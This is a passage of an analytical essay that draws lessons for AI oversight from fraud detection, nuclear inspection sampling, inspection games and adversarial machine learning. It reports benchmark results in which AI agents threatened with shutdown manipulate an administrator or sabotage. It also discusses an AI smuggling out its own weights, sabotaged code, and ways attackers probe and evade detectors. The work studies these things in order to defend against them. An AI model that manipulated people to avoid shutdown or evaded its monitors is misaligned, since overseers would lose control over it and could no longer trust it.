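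The correction follows from Bayes' rule. Let β be the share of harmless cases that the developer kept, *q* the model's output and *p* the probability in real traffic. Keeping only a share β of the harmless cases multiplies the odds that a case is bad by 1/β. The model's odds, *q*/(1 − *q*), are therefore too high by that factor, and multiplying them by β gives the real odds:

*p*/(1 − *p*) = β*q*/(1 − *q*)

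Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = β*q* / (β*q* − *q* + 1)

If a developer kept 1% of the harmless cases for training and the model outputs 0.9, then *p* = 0.009/0.109, or about 0.083. So a case that appears 90% likely to be bad has only about a 1 in 12 chance of being bad. If frauds make up 0.2% of all cases and the training data has equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate cases, β is about 0.002, and an output of 0.9 means the probability of fraud is below 2%.

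The correction does not change the order of one model's scores, so it does not affect a team that only checks the 100 highest-scoring cases. It does affect a team that sets a threshold from costs, or that averages the scores of two models whose developers thinned the data to different degrees.

The formula also assumes that the developer discarded harmless cases at random. Suppose a team building a monitor for chemical weapons keeps every harmless conversation about chemistry, because these are hard to classify, but only 1% of other harmless conversations. The team discarded no chemistry conversations, so an output of 0.9 for one of them needs no correction. Applying β = 0.01 to all conversations would reduce that output to 0.083 and could hide a real threat. The formula cannot be used at all for investigators' labels, because investigators choose which cases to check based on their scores.

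Anyone who knows Bayes' rule can derive this correction, and an AI researcher would probably learn it in machine learning first. It is the same adjustment that turned a probe's output of 0.99 into a probability of about 1% in the earlier calibration example.

### Checking cases that nobody flagged

Checking alarms shows how many are false, but not how many bad cases the monitor missed. To estimate that, somebody has to check a random sample of the cases that raised no alarm.

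Suppose AI agents complete a million runs a day, and reviewers confirm 50 of the monitor's alarms as real. They then check 3,000 random runs without an alarm and find nothing wrong. By the rule of 3, the 95% upper limit on the share of bad runs among those without an alarm is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. That still allows about 1,000 missed cases a day. The monitor's detection rate could be 100%, or it could be below 5%, since 50/1,050 is 4.8%. To show that the monitor catches at least half of the bad runs, the reviewers would have to check about 60,000 runs without finding one. (How many items to check is an old question in arms inspection and auditing.)

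The reviewers' mistakes weaken the result further. If they recognise only half of the bad runs they read, the true rate could still be 2 in 1,000 even if they find none in 3,000.

Reviewers can check runs just below the alarm threshold more often than others, as long as they record the chance of choosing each run. For example, they might check 1,000 of the 10,000 runs closest to the threshold. If three are bad, each represents ten, so the estimate is 30 missed cases in that group. If they spread the other 2,000 checks over the remaining 990,000 runs and find nothing bad, those runs could still contain nearly 1,500 missed cases. Attacks that get very low scores are therefore the hardest to rule out.

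Dal Pozzolo and colleagues write that investigators would ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine, because each such check leaves a risky payment unchecked. Based on the figures in their experiment, investigators who gave five of their 100 daily checks to random cards would miss up to two fraudulent cards a day and would need 600 days to reach 3,000 random checks.

AI reviewers could make it practical to check many more runs at random. A developer could have a capable model read several thousand unflagged runs a day and pass anything suspicious to a person. But a model that shares the monitor's blind spots would approve the same bad runs, so people, or a method that works very differently from the monitor, should check at least some of the random sample.

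Random checks are better for measuring misses than for finding new attacks. In the two-scheme example, 105 frauds went unnoticed. If they were among a million payments, a random sample of 3,000 would have about a 27% chance of including at least one.

### Learning from unchecked alarms

The opposite task is to find the harmless cases among the alarms. Yan and colleagues studied this for monitors that watch AI agents. In their four main tests, 39.4% to 57.9% of alarms were false, or 239 of 510 overall.

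These percentages depend heavily on the dataset. On a larger benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, only 638 of 4,054 alarms (16%) were false. For the monitor Granite Guardian, the share of false alarms was 58% on one benchmark and 26% on the other. For another monitor, AgentDoG, it was 45% and 9%. All the figures come from test scenarios. Unsafe runs are probably much less common in ordinary work, so a larger share of alarms would be false there.

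The monitors' risk scores did not help find the false alarms. Yan and colleagues reviewed the 27 alarms with the lowest scores, 5% of the total, and found that 12 were false. A random sample of the same size would have contained between 12 and 13 false alarms on average.

Their alternative uses *positive-unlabelled learning*, a branch of machine learning for cases where someone has confirmed examples of one class and a mixture of unlabelled ones. Here the confirmed examples are 40 runs that are known to be safe and raised no alarm. The unlabelled ones are several hundred alarms, some real and some false. The difficulty resembles the one with investigators' labels. The 40 safe runs all passed the monitor, while the false alarms are safe runs that did not, so the known examples are unlike the ones to find. The method deals with this in four steps:

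1. It trains a classifier to tell the safe runs from the alarms. This shows what the monitor reacts to, which is different from what is unsafe.
2. It adjusts the safe examples so that they look more like runs the monitor would flag, and avoids treating plausible false alarms as unsafe during training.
3. It trains three models from different random starting points and teaches a fourth to reproduce the order on which they roughly agree.
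4. It refines that order using similarities between alarms and between tasks.

Among the first 27 alarms in the new order, an average of 22.7 were false, compared with 17 for the best earlier method and 18 for a small language model that judged the runs again. The ranking was much less impressive over the whole list, with an AUROC of 0.617, meaning that a false alarm ranked above a real one only 62% of the time.

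Nobody should use this ranking to dismiss alarms automatically. On the larger benchmark, only 94 of the roughly 200 alarms ranked most likely to be false were false. That is nearly three times as many as a random choice would find, but more than half of the 200 were real. Yan and colleagues intend the ranking only as an order for human review, and they leave the original alarms in force.

Fraud investigators would start at the other end of the list, with the cases most likely to be real. Clearing false alarms first makes sense if each unresolved alarm holds up someone's legitimate work, but it delays the cases that matter most if the aim is to stop harm.

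Yan and colleagues cite research on selection bias in machine learning but none on fraud detection, so knowledge of selective labels reached AI safety through the former. Their method does not use reviewers' verdicts on alarms, although a team working through the list will produce more of them every day. The card experiment suggests that these verdicts would be especially valuable for retraining, which could be tested on the same benchmarks.

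### A theory of human fraud applied to AI agents

Criminologists have also supplied AI safety with an idea about why people commit fraud. The *fraud triangle* grew out of the work of Donald Cressey, who published a study of embezzlers in 1953. It holds that people commit fraud only when they feel some pressure, such as debt, see an opportunity, and have a rationalisation that makes the act seem acceptable.

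*AM-BENCH* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts this to AI agents, crediting Cressey and later writers. Pressure becomes a threat to something an agent would need for almost any goal, such as its continued operation, tools or access to data. Opportunity becomes an opening for one of seven kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sabotage. Rationalisation becomes four yes-or-no questions about the agent's written reasoning: whether the agent noticed the threat, noticed the opportunity, recognised that taking it would be wrong, and gave a reason for its choice.

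The benchmark has 35 scenarios, one for each combination of five threats and seven industries. In one, an office assistant called ARIA reads in its email that the company will shut it down on 8 May. It also learns that an administrator, Lena Ortiz, can extend its operation. The scenario tests whether ARIA simply does its work or tries to manipulate her. The researchers ran each scenario 25 times on ten models, and repeated the tests without the threat, without the opportunity, and without either. The table gives the percentage of runs with misbehaviour for seven of the models.

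| Model | Neither | Opportunity only | Threat only | Threat and opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3 | 34.5 | 34.9 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.7 | 35.1 | 14.1 | 54.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 1.3 | 31.2 | 9.5 | 36.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1 | 18.4 | 6.7 | 33.1 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.8 | 20.2 | 5.0 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

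None of these is among the strongest models now available. An AI judge scored the runs, and a human expert checked 105 of them. The two agreed well, but the judge often labelled neutral phrases as malicious, so the rates may be somewhat too high.

Threat and opportunity clearly affect behaviour, since the models almost never misbehaved when both were absent. The triangle holds that people need both to commit fraud, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still misbehaved in about a third of runs with only one of them. For GPT-5.4 nano, removing the threat made no clear difference.

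These results may not refute the theory, because pressure and opportunity may never have been fully absent. The agents still had email and other tools when the researchers removed the planted opportunity, and an instruction to complete a task may itself be a kind of pressure. But if some pressure and some opportunity are always present, no experiment could show that they are necessary.

Rationalisation fits worst. It lets people keep seeing themselves as honest, and nothing in the benchmark shows that an AI agent has such a self-image to protect. The four questions measure whether the agent's text shows that it understood the situation, not whether it made excuses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met all four conditions in 99.8% of runs and almost never misbehaved, so meeting them did not indicate that an agent was excusing misconduct. Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 54.6% of runs but met all four conditions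 in only 30%, so at least 45% of its misbehaving runs failed one or more of them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its decision, so these runs do not prove that the model misunderstood what it was doing.

The triangle has been more useful as a plan for experiments than as an explanation. Following it, the researchers varied threat and opportunity separately and found that opportunity alone caused more misbehaviour than threat alone in seven of the ten models. A developer can't guarantee that an agent will never read that it is going to be replaced, but can control whose records it may edit and whose approval it needs.

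## Inspection and auditing: how many items to check, and when

Nuclear inspectors, tax auditors and people who oversee AI agents leave most items unchecked because each check takes time or money. The party under inspection may plan its cheating around the checks it expects. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes this kind of inspection from quality control in a factory, where defects happen by accident.

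Fraud investigators can start with the payments that a model ranks as suspicious, but a nuclear inspector may have only a list of containers whose records all look normal. The inspector can use sampling statistics to work out how many containers to check to be fairly sure of finding any cheating that has already happened. Game theory can help the inspector decide how often to check in order to deter cheating, but it requires assumptions about what a potential cheat wants.

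### The size of the sample

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A plant's operator declares a list of *N* items, such as containers of uranium, and inspectors measure *n* of them at random. Suppose the operator has secretly emptied *d* containers. Each of these has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of staying out of the sample. If *d* is small compared with *N*, the chance that the sample misses all of them is about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. The inspectors choose the largest chance of missing everything that they can accept, β, and solve for *n*:

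*n* ≈ *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*))

The IAEA (1982) gives this formula in its technical manual and rounds the result up. With 1,000 items, 10 of them altered, and β = 0.05, inspectors have to check 259. The table shows how this number changes with *d* and how well a sample of 259 would do in each case.

| Altered items among 1,000 | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Chance of finding at least one with 259 checks |
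|---|---|---|
| 50 | 59 | more than 99.9% |
| 10 | 259 | 95% |
| 5 | 451 | 78% |
| 2 | 777 | 45% |
| 1 | 950 | 26% |

If a single altered item is enough to do harm, inspectors who want a 95% chance of finding it have to check 95% of the items, and no sampling method can reduce that number.

Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that an exact calculation requires at most three fewer checks than the approximation in any case relevant to nuclear safeguards. For 10 altered items in 1,000, the exact calculation requires 258 checks.

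When *d* is large, the formula reduces to about 3*N*/*d* for β = 0.05, which is another form of the rule of 3. An AI researcher who knows that rule from statistics therefore already knows part of the inspectors' result. The rest concerns how to choose *d*.

### What the cheat needs

IAEA inspectors decide how many items to check by asking how many would have to be bad for cheating to succeed, whereas a statistician would usually ask how many are bad. The inspectors start from a goal amount, the quantity of material whose loss they want to detect, and divide it by the amount in each item. In one of the manual's examples, a fuel plant has 12,000 containers with 20 kg of uranium each, and the goal amount is 1,500 kg. Someone who took everything from each container would have to empty 75 to get that much, so inspectors need to check 470.

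A careful thief might take a little from many containers instead. The inspectors' crudest test may be tipping a container to feel whether its weight is roughly right. Suppose this test detects only losses above 20%. A thief who stays just below that limit needs 375 containers to collect 1,500 kg. Finding one of these takes an accurate measurement, but there are so many that 96 measurements are enough. The inspectors therefore apply the crude test to 470 containers and the accurate one to 96.

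The thief could also spread the theft across the plant. The manual divides the plant into seven groups of items and calculates the sample for each group as if the whole 1,500 kg were missing from it. In one scenario, the thief takes 600 kg from each of two groups and the remaining 300 kg from three others. The chance of escaping detection is about 30% in each of the two main groups but 4.4% overall, because the thief has to escape in all five. However the thief divides the theft, the overall chance of escape stays at about 5% or less. The manual also calculates the sample sizes using game theory, assuming the thief and the inspector each choose their best strategy, and gets nearly the same numbers (for instance, 479 instead of 470 for the largest share of the uranium).

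This way of planning would also work for AI agents when the harm requires many separate acts. An AI system that tried to smuggle out a copy of its own weights in small messages would have to send many of them, and a reviewer would need to catch only one. But a single hidden flaw in an important program might be enough for sabotage, which puts the developer in the bottom row of the table. For a million runs a day, that row requires 950,000 checks. In that case, a cheap monitor that reads every run makes more sense than checking a sample.

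Agent runs also differ from containers in how much harm each can do. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines the assumption that all items in a group hold the same amount of material. If some hold more, a thief who knows which ones needs fewer of them, so a sample sized on that assumption is too small. A developer could reduce this problem by grouping runs by the agent's permissions and checking nearly all the runs in the most dangerous group.

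The basic formula assumes that a check always detects an altered item. *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination* (Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann) extends it to instruments that can miss one. If a check detects an altered item with probability *q*, and misses are independent, the required sample grows to *n*/*q*. A reviewer who detects 80% of sabotaged runs would have to read 324 runs instead of 259. If only one run were sabotaged, that reviewer would have only an 80% chance of finding it even after reading all 1,000.

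None of the papers on AI monitors discussed so far plans its checks based on how many bad acts an adversary would need. The method is therefore a candidate for a lost result, but a weak one, because some AI safety researchers study how to allocate a limited audit budget.

### Making cheating unprofitable

Inspectors would rather prevent cheating than discover it. The mathematical study of this problem began with arms control in the 1960s, according to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey that also covers auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

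A ticket inspection on a train is a simple example. Let *G* be what a passenger gains by travelling without a ticket, *L* the fine, *p* the chance of meeting an inspector and *q* the chance that the inspector notices. The passenger gains *G* for certain and expects to lose *pqL*, so cheating does not pay if

*p* ≥ *G*/(*qL*)

If the ticket costs €3, the fine is €60 and inspectors notice 90% of the time, they need to check at least 5.6% of passengers. (If a cheat who is caught also loses the gain, as when inspectors recover stolen uranium, *L* includes that loss.)

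Inspectors sometimes fine honest passengers by mistake. If this happens in a share *f* of checks on honest passengers, they also face an expected fine, and *q* − *f* replaces *q* in the formula. With *f* = 10%, the required rate rises to 6.25%. If the formula gives a value above 1, even checking everyone will not deter cheating, and the only remedies are a larger penalty, a smaller gain or a better check.

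The calculation has to use the detection rate for the cheat's best method. If inspectors recognised a good forgery only 10% of the time, they would have to check half of all passengers. If they checked between 5.6% and 50%, cheats would buy forgeries instead of stopping. The biometric rule of reporting the worst attack applies for the same reason.

All of this assumes that the passenger cares about the fine, has a rough idea of *p* and *q*, and weighs expected gains against expected losses. A higher fine would not deter someone who forgot to buy a ticket or someone with no money to pay it. The sample-size formula does not depend on these assumptions, because it gives the chance of finding altered items whatever the reason for altering them.

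### Why inspectors stop inspecting

Inspectors also have motives. If checks deter everyone from cheating, they find nothing, and an inspector who has to justify the cost of checking may stop, which would make cheating worthwhile again.

Suppose each check costs €2 and catching a cheat is worth €20 to the railway. If checks detect 90% of cheats, checking is worthwhile only when more than 11% of passengers cheat. In the game's equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, 11% of passengers cheat and inspectors check 5.6% of passengers. Doubling the fine to €120 halves the share checked to 2.8%, but 11% of passengers still cheat, because that share depends only on the inspectors' costs and rewards. Theorists call this the *paradox of penalties*. In laboratory experiments, higher penalties reduced inspection, as predicted, but they also reduced cheating more than the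 theory predicts.

The railway can avoid the paradox by announcing that it will check slightly more than 5.6% of passengers, whatever the checks find, and then doing so. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir call this kind of commitment *leadership*. AI developers are unusually well placed to do it, because a program can select runs at random and keep the rate fixed even after a thousand clean results. Someone can still lower the rate to save money, much as analysts add exclusions to a noisy rule.

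The timing of checks matters too, especially if the other side can see them. Von Stengel (2014) generalises a 1962 game in which an inspector has to spread a limited number of inspections over a larger number of periods. The smallest version has two periods and one inspection. Suppose a cheater gains 1 point from an undetected violation and loses 1 point from a detected one. If the inspector always inspects in the same period, the cheater can commit a violation in the other and gain 1 point.

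The inspector's best plan is to inspect in the first period with probability *x*. A cheat who acts at once then expects a payoff of (1 − *x*) − *x* = 1 − 2*x*. A cheat who waits can act safely if the inspector has already used the inspection and otherwise stays honest, so waiting is worth *x*. The two payoffs are equal when *x* = 1/3, so the inspector should hold the inspection back two times out of three, because it deters cheating only while it remains unused. The published version, *Recursive inspection games* (Von Stengel, 2016), also considers an inspector who commits to the random schedule, and finds that the other party then behaves legally for as long as inspections remain.

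An AI developer can read transcripts without the agent noticing, so the agent need not learn how much of the inspection budget is left. But random checks on irreversible actions have to happen before the action, when the agent may be able to see them.

### Penalties in the training of AI models

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to a pair of AI models. A *solver* answers questions, and an *auditor* decides whether to check the answers. The solver gets an extra benefit from misbehaving, for example because training has rewarded answers that merely sound right. In equilibrium, the auditor checks with a probability equal to that benefit divided by the difference in reward between passing and failing an audit. The ticket formula gives the same result when the inspector makes no mistakes.

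The share of good answers depends only on the auditor's rewards:

share of good answers = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)

If a catch earns 1 point, an audit deducts 0.2 points and false alarms carry no penalty, 80% of answers are good. Adding a 1-point penalty for false alarms lowers this to 40%, because the auditor has less reason to audit and the solver can get away with more bad answers. Agarwal and colleagues credit the paradox of penalties to earlier research on inspection games, citing the 2002 survey and many works on auditing. They also name several other papers that apply such games to AI oversight. At least some AI safety researchers therefore use inspection games and credit the earlier research.

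Two learning models would not reliably settle into the equilibrium, so the researchers let a controller change the rewards during training. Both models started as copies of a small coding model with seven billion parameters. The solver either wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or declined to write one. After each of 80 rounds, the controller chose one of eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had recently given good results. The table gives the share of held-out samples in which the solver submitted a wrong program. This share was 61.9% at the start of training.

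| Training method | Wrong programs at the end |
|---|---|
| Solver and auditor, changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |

The share of wrong programs fell by about half, but mainly because the solver learned to decline tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the trained solver submitted wrong programs for 57% of tasks, compared with 85% for the original model. When it had to answer every task, it failed 85% of them, so it had become no better at solving these problems. It did choose well which tasks to decline, since 99% of its forced answers to the declined tasks were wrong.

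The run with fixed default rewards matches the theory most closely. Midway through training, the auditor declined to test 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues explain that correct programs had become common, which left the auditor too little reason to check. That can be only part of the explanation, because about 60% of held-out samples were still wrong at the end. The rewards may be another reason. The auditor lost 2 points for an invalid test and earned 1 for a successful one, but received no penalty for ignoring a wrong program. Once the auditor had stopped testing, a wrong program earned the solver 0.1 points, the same as declining. The solver then had no reason to decline, as the ticket formula would predict for a train without inspectors.

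It is less clear that the controller's choices caused the improvement. Over the 80 rounds, it used each set of rewards between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of the sets' values were almost identical. Changing the rewards at random might have worked as well, but none of the three comparison runs did that. Each method also had only one training run.

The results do not require an AI model that fears punishment or reasons about it. Agarwal and colleagues call a model "incentivized" only when the training signal makes a behaviour more probable, so the penalties work only while training continues. Once a developer has fixed a model's weights, catching it in a lie does not change its next answer, unless the developer retrains it or the model takes possible retraining into account. Random checks of a deployed model can still find misbehaviour, but the deterrence formula may not apply.

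The experiment also tested incompetence more than cheating, because the solver was mostly unable to write the programs. A saboteur could do the work properly but chooses not to. To test deterrence more directly, researchers could train a capable model on tasks where a shortcut earns more reward than honest work, vary the audit rate and the penalty separately, and see whether the shortcuts stop near the predicted audit rate. They should include one shortcut that auditors rarely notice, since the formula predicts that the model will switch to it.

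Economists have also studied how to keep the auditor working. Agarwal and colleagues cite a result showing that an employer can keep a monitor honest by occasionally arranging a violation and checking whether the monitor reports it. They propose a related safeguard, in which a judge reviews a random sample of the answers the auditor did not flag.

### What AI policy has borrowed from nuclear inspection

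People who write about AI policy often refer to nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it. The works fall into four areas: the early years of a new technology, security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

Most of the borrowed ideas concern institutions and strategy. Several authors discuss an "IAEA for AI", though most also stress its limits, because software is harder to monitor than uranium and private companies build most AI software. Others adapt nuclear deterrence, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, or the rules on who pays for a reactor accident. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where AI and nuclear technology differ, for instance by showing which policies would fail.

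The review repeatedly discusses what inspectors could verify. Many of the authors it covers doubt that anyone could verify software and suggest tracking advanced chips, much as inspectors track uranium. The review does not discuss how many chips an inspector would have to check, or how to choose them. Some of the 43 works it covers may still do so, and one of them, Mauricio Baker's 2023 study of how states verified nuclear arms control, would be a natural place to look. The review selected works on governance, so it would have passed over a technical paper on sampling.

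The inspectors' formula would suit chips better than transcripts, because chips are countable and a secret project to train a large model would need many of them. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips under a treaty, and diverting 1,000 would be a serious violation. Inspectors would have to try to locate only about 300 chips, chosen at random from the declared list, for a 95% chance of discovering that some were missing. To have the same chance of detecting a diversion of 100 chips, they would need to check about 3,000. The calculation covers only declared chips, so a country that kept a second, undeclared data centre would pass the inspection.

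## Adversarial machine learning: an earlier gap that was noticed

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against these attacks. It began with spam filters around 2004. About ten years later, researchers in image recognition met similar problems and solved some of them again from scratch. Security researchers complained in print, which left a record of what the newcomers missed and how the two groups came together.

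### Spammers who adapt

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game, much as inspection theorists treat cheating. A simple filter gives each word a weight and blocks a message whose total weight exceeds a threshold. The spammer can alter the message, but each change has a cost, because a garbled advertisement sells less. The spammer looks for the cheapest changes that bring the total below the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than the delivery is worth.

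Suppose delivery is worth 5 units to a spammer. Disguising a suspicious word costs 2 units and lowers the message's spam score by 3 points, and adding a harmless word costs 1 unit and lowers it by 1 point. Getting a message that is 4 points over the threshold through the filter costs 3 units, so the spammer makes the changes. For a message 8 points over, the changes would cost 6 units, so the spammer gives up. A filter that anticipates these changes can make evasion unprofitable without making it impossible. In the paper's experiments, such a filter did much better than a standard one.

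Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knows everything about the other, and admitted that this is unlikely in practice. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek instead assumed that the attacker sends test messages and sees which ones the filter blocks. They proved that the attacker can find a nearly optimal disguise with a manageable number of tests if the filter works by adding up weights. If the filter records only whether each word is present, and all changes count equally, the disguise needs at most twice the minimum number of changes.

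Small changes to spam messages can make such a filter miss many more of them. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) added one harmless word to each spam message in a standard dataset. The share of spam that the filter missed rose from 19% to 50% on average, though the results varied widely between repetitions.

### Changes that people cannot see

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter a deep network's answer. They wanted to understand what such networks learn, not how to stop attackers such as spammers. They expected the object or its background to change noticeably, but the changes were almost invisible. Researchers call these altered inputs *adversarial examples*.

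*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples mainly because they behave much like linear models, which add up weighted inputs as a spam filter does. In a linear model, tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the score. For example, if the model multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of +0.05 or −0.05, shifting every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 5. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only 0.05. An email has far fewer words than an image has pixels, so a spammer has to make a few large changes instead of thousands of tiny ones.

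### What the later researchers repeated

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, objected to the growing habit of dating adversarial machine learning from 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues presented their paper at a conference. Their timeline starts with the spam research of 2004, and they mention an earlier study of fake fingerprints. They argue that research on deep networks had independently rediscovered many earlier findings. The table gives four of their examples, dated by conference publication.

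| Idea | Earlier work | Deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining a classifier on simulated attacks | 2004 | 2014 |
| Practising on a substitute model when the real one is hidden | 2013 | 2017 |
| Improving an attack step by step, within a limit on the total change | 2013 | 2018 |
| Aiming for a confident mistake instead of the smallest change | 2013 | 2017 |

Biggio co-wrote the 2013 paper behind the last three rows, so he has a personal stake in the comparison. The dates are easy to check, but whether two methods count as the same idea is a matter of judgement.

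One case suggests that the repetition did harm. In 2016, security researchers published a defence called distillation, which made it hard for attackers to calculate which changes to an input would fool a network. The next year, an attack using a substitute model defeated it. According to Biggio and Roli, this attack relied on the principle from the 2013 paper. Someone who had taken that paper into account might have tested the defence against such an attack before publishing it.

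But the older field had recently made a similar mistake. In 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files. Their strongest attack succeeded with only 0.025% of the files, and they suggested that the nonlinearity protected the detector. But their attack was suited to linear models, and a year later they used the method from Biggio's paper to show that nonlinear detectors were vulnerable too. Deep-learning researchers therefore couldn't have learned this from the spam papers of 2004, because security researchers were still working it out when Szegedy and colleagues made their discovery.

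### The case for a different phenomenon

The deep-learning findings seem to be more than a repetition of earlier work. A spam filter can be expected to fail when a spammer rewrites the message. Szegedy and colleagues found a failure that was harder to explain. Their networks classified new images accurately but failed on altered versions that looked the same to a person. The researchers suggested that images that cause such failures might be extremely rare in natural data but lie close to almost every natural image, and they left the question open.

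Goodfellow and colleagues found it even more intriguing that the same altered image often fools networks with different designs and training data. The 2013 security paper had also shown that attacks can carry over between models trained on different data, but only for models of the same type.

The two groups also had different aims. The smallest change that fools a network is a good measure of its sensitivity, but an attacker will make larger changes if they work more reliably. Biggio and Roli accept this distinction and describe the gradient-based discoveries of 2013 as parallel, with different starting points. (A gradient measures how each small change to an input would affect the model's score.) Their complaint is stronger about the period that followed, when deep-learning researchers began to propose defences and needed ways to test them.

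### How to test a defence

By then, security researchers had worked out that a test should specify the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows, and what the attacker can change. The goal might be to slip past a detector, make it useless through false alarms, or extract private information. The attacker's knowledge may include the training data, the features, the algorithm and its final settings. The changes an attacker can make may be limited. Someone disguising a malicious program, for example, has to keep it working.

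Testers should then increase the strength of the attack gradually and plot how performance falls. A classifier that is more accurate without an attack may do worse under a strong one, so testers who rely on a single accuracy figure may choose the wrong system. Biggio and Roli also insist that the attacker in the test must know the defence and adapt to it, because surviving an attack designed for another system is almost no evidence of security.

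Deep-learning researchers took up these ideas unevenly. By 2016, some described attackers' goals and knowledge, though Biggio and Roli note that one paper used the older terms "targeted" and "indiscriminate" in a new sense. Adaptive attacks took longer to become standard. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted, and circumvented seven. This was five years after the 2013 discoveries and fourteen years after Dalvi and colleagues modelled an attacker who knows the filter.

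The principle later became common. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed papers from the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Twenty-four of these papers proposed or studied defences, and most assumed an attacker with complete knowledge. The vocabulary was still inconsistent, since one paper's "grey-box" attacker matched another's "white-box" attacker.

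### How the two literatures met

Spam research and deep learning were complementary in Swanson's sense, and surveys such as *Wild Patterns* ended their separation by citing both. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of both early deep-learning papers, gave Biggio and Roli feedback on their timeline. By 2020, Rios Insua and colleagues could present the work from Dalvi to adversarial examples as a single history.

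Some researchers also began to work in both fields. In 2017, Goodfellow and several security researchers published the substitute-model attack at a security conference. That same year, Biggio, David Freeman (who works at Meta) and others edited the proceedings of a workshop on AI and security. Carlini and Wagner presented a paper at that workshop on how to get around ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Freeman later co-wrote *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*.

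Shared venues seem to have helped less than one might expect. In 2007, six years before the work on deep networks, a leading machine learning conference hosted a workshop on adversaries in computer security, yet most of the repetition in the table came later. Perhaps the workshop attracted only people who already cared about security. Nobody appears to have measured how much the surveys, the people or the venues contributed. Deep-learning researchers might have reached the same conclusions on their own as their defences kept failing.

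### Attackers who guess

As researchers on the two subjects came together, another gap remained between research and practice. Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, counted more than 2,300 papers in six years, while almost 90% of surveyed organisations said they were not equipped to protect their models. According to Apruzzese and colleagues' 2023 slides, their project grew out of a July 2022 seminar where participants from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess".

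Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers about attacks on machine learning or defences against them in the conference proceedings they reviewed. Of these, 89% considered only deep learning and 63% used image data. Five percent dealt with malicious software, phishing (fake websites that steal passwords) or intrusion detection, even though the field started with such problems. One paper in five tested a real system.

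Apruzzese and colleagues examined a security company's phishing detector to find out what attackers do. The detector had processed hundreds of thousands of web pages in July 2022 and marked 9,174 as uncertain. The researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that might have been adversarial examples. The attackers appeared to have used simple tricks, such as blurring, cropping or omitting a company's logo, and nothing suggested that they had calculated gradients. The researchers acknowledge that they can't prove this without asking the attackers.

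Their sample is also limited to pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A sophisticated attacker would try to get a page classified as harmless with high confidence, and such a page would never have reached the analysts, just as payments with low scores seldom reach fraud investigators.

The paper's study of a contest is useful for anyone who measures how hard a monitor is to defeat. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would pass them, and the organisers ranked successful teams by how few queries they sent to the detectors. Four teams succeeded completely:

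| Place | Queries | What is known about the effort |
|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | Two people, finished after 42 days |
| Second | 343 | Not published |
| Third | 608 | One person, finished after 12 days |
| Fourth | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human work |

The winners used the fewest queries but probably spent the most human time. The 42 days somewhat overstate their work, because they deliberately waited to see what others did. A tester who reports only the number of attempts needed to get past an AI monitor could therefore mistake an easy automated attack for a hard one.

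Later work broadly agrees about the gap. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues) surveyed 271 practitioners and found that the attacks researchers study are relevant, but that research often assumes attackers have more access than they really would. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse et al.) could collect only 32 incidents, many of which happened because ordinary security practice was neglected. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, but it cites Apruzzese for this, so it adds no independent support.

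Worst-case testing may be more realistic for AI systems than it was for phishing, because training a model against its monitor in effect automates the search for the monitor's weaknesses. A person attacking a chatbot by typing requests is still more likely to try low-effort guesses than to run such a search.

### Six comparisons between AI safety and cybersecurity

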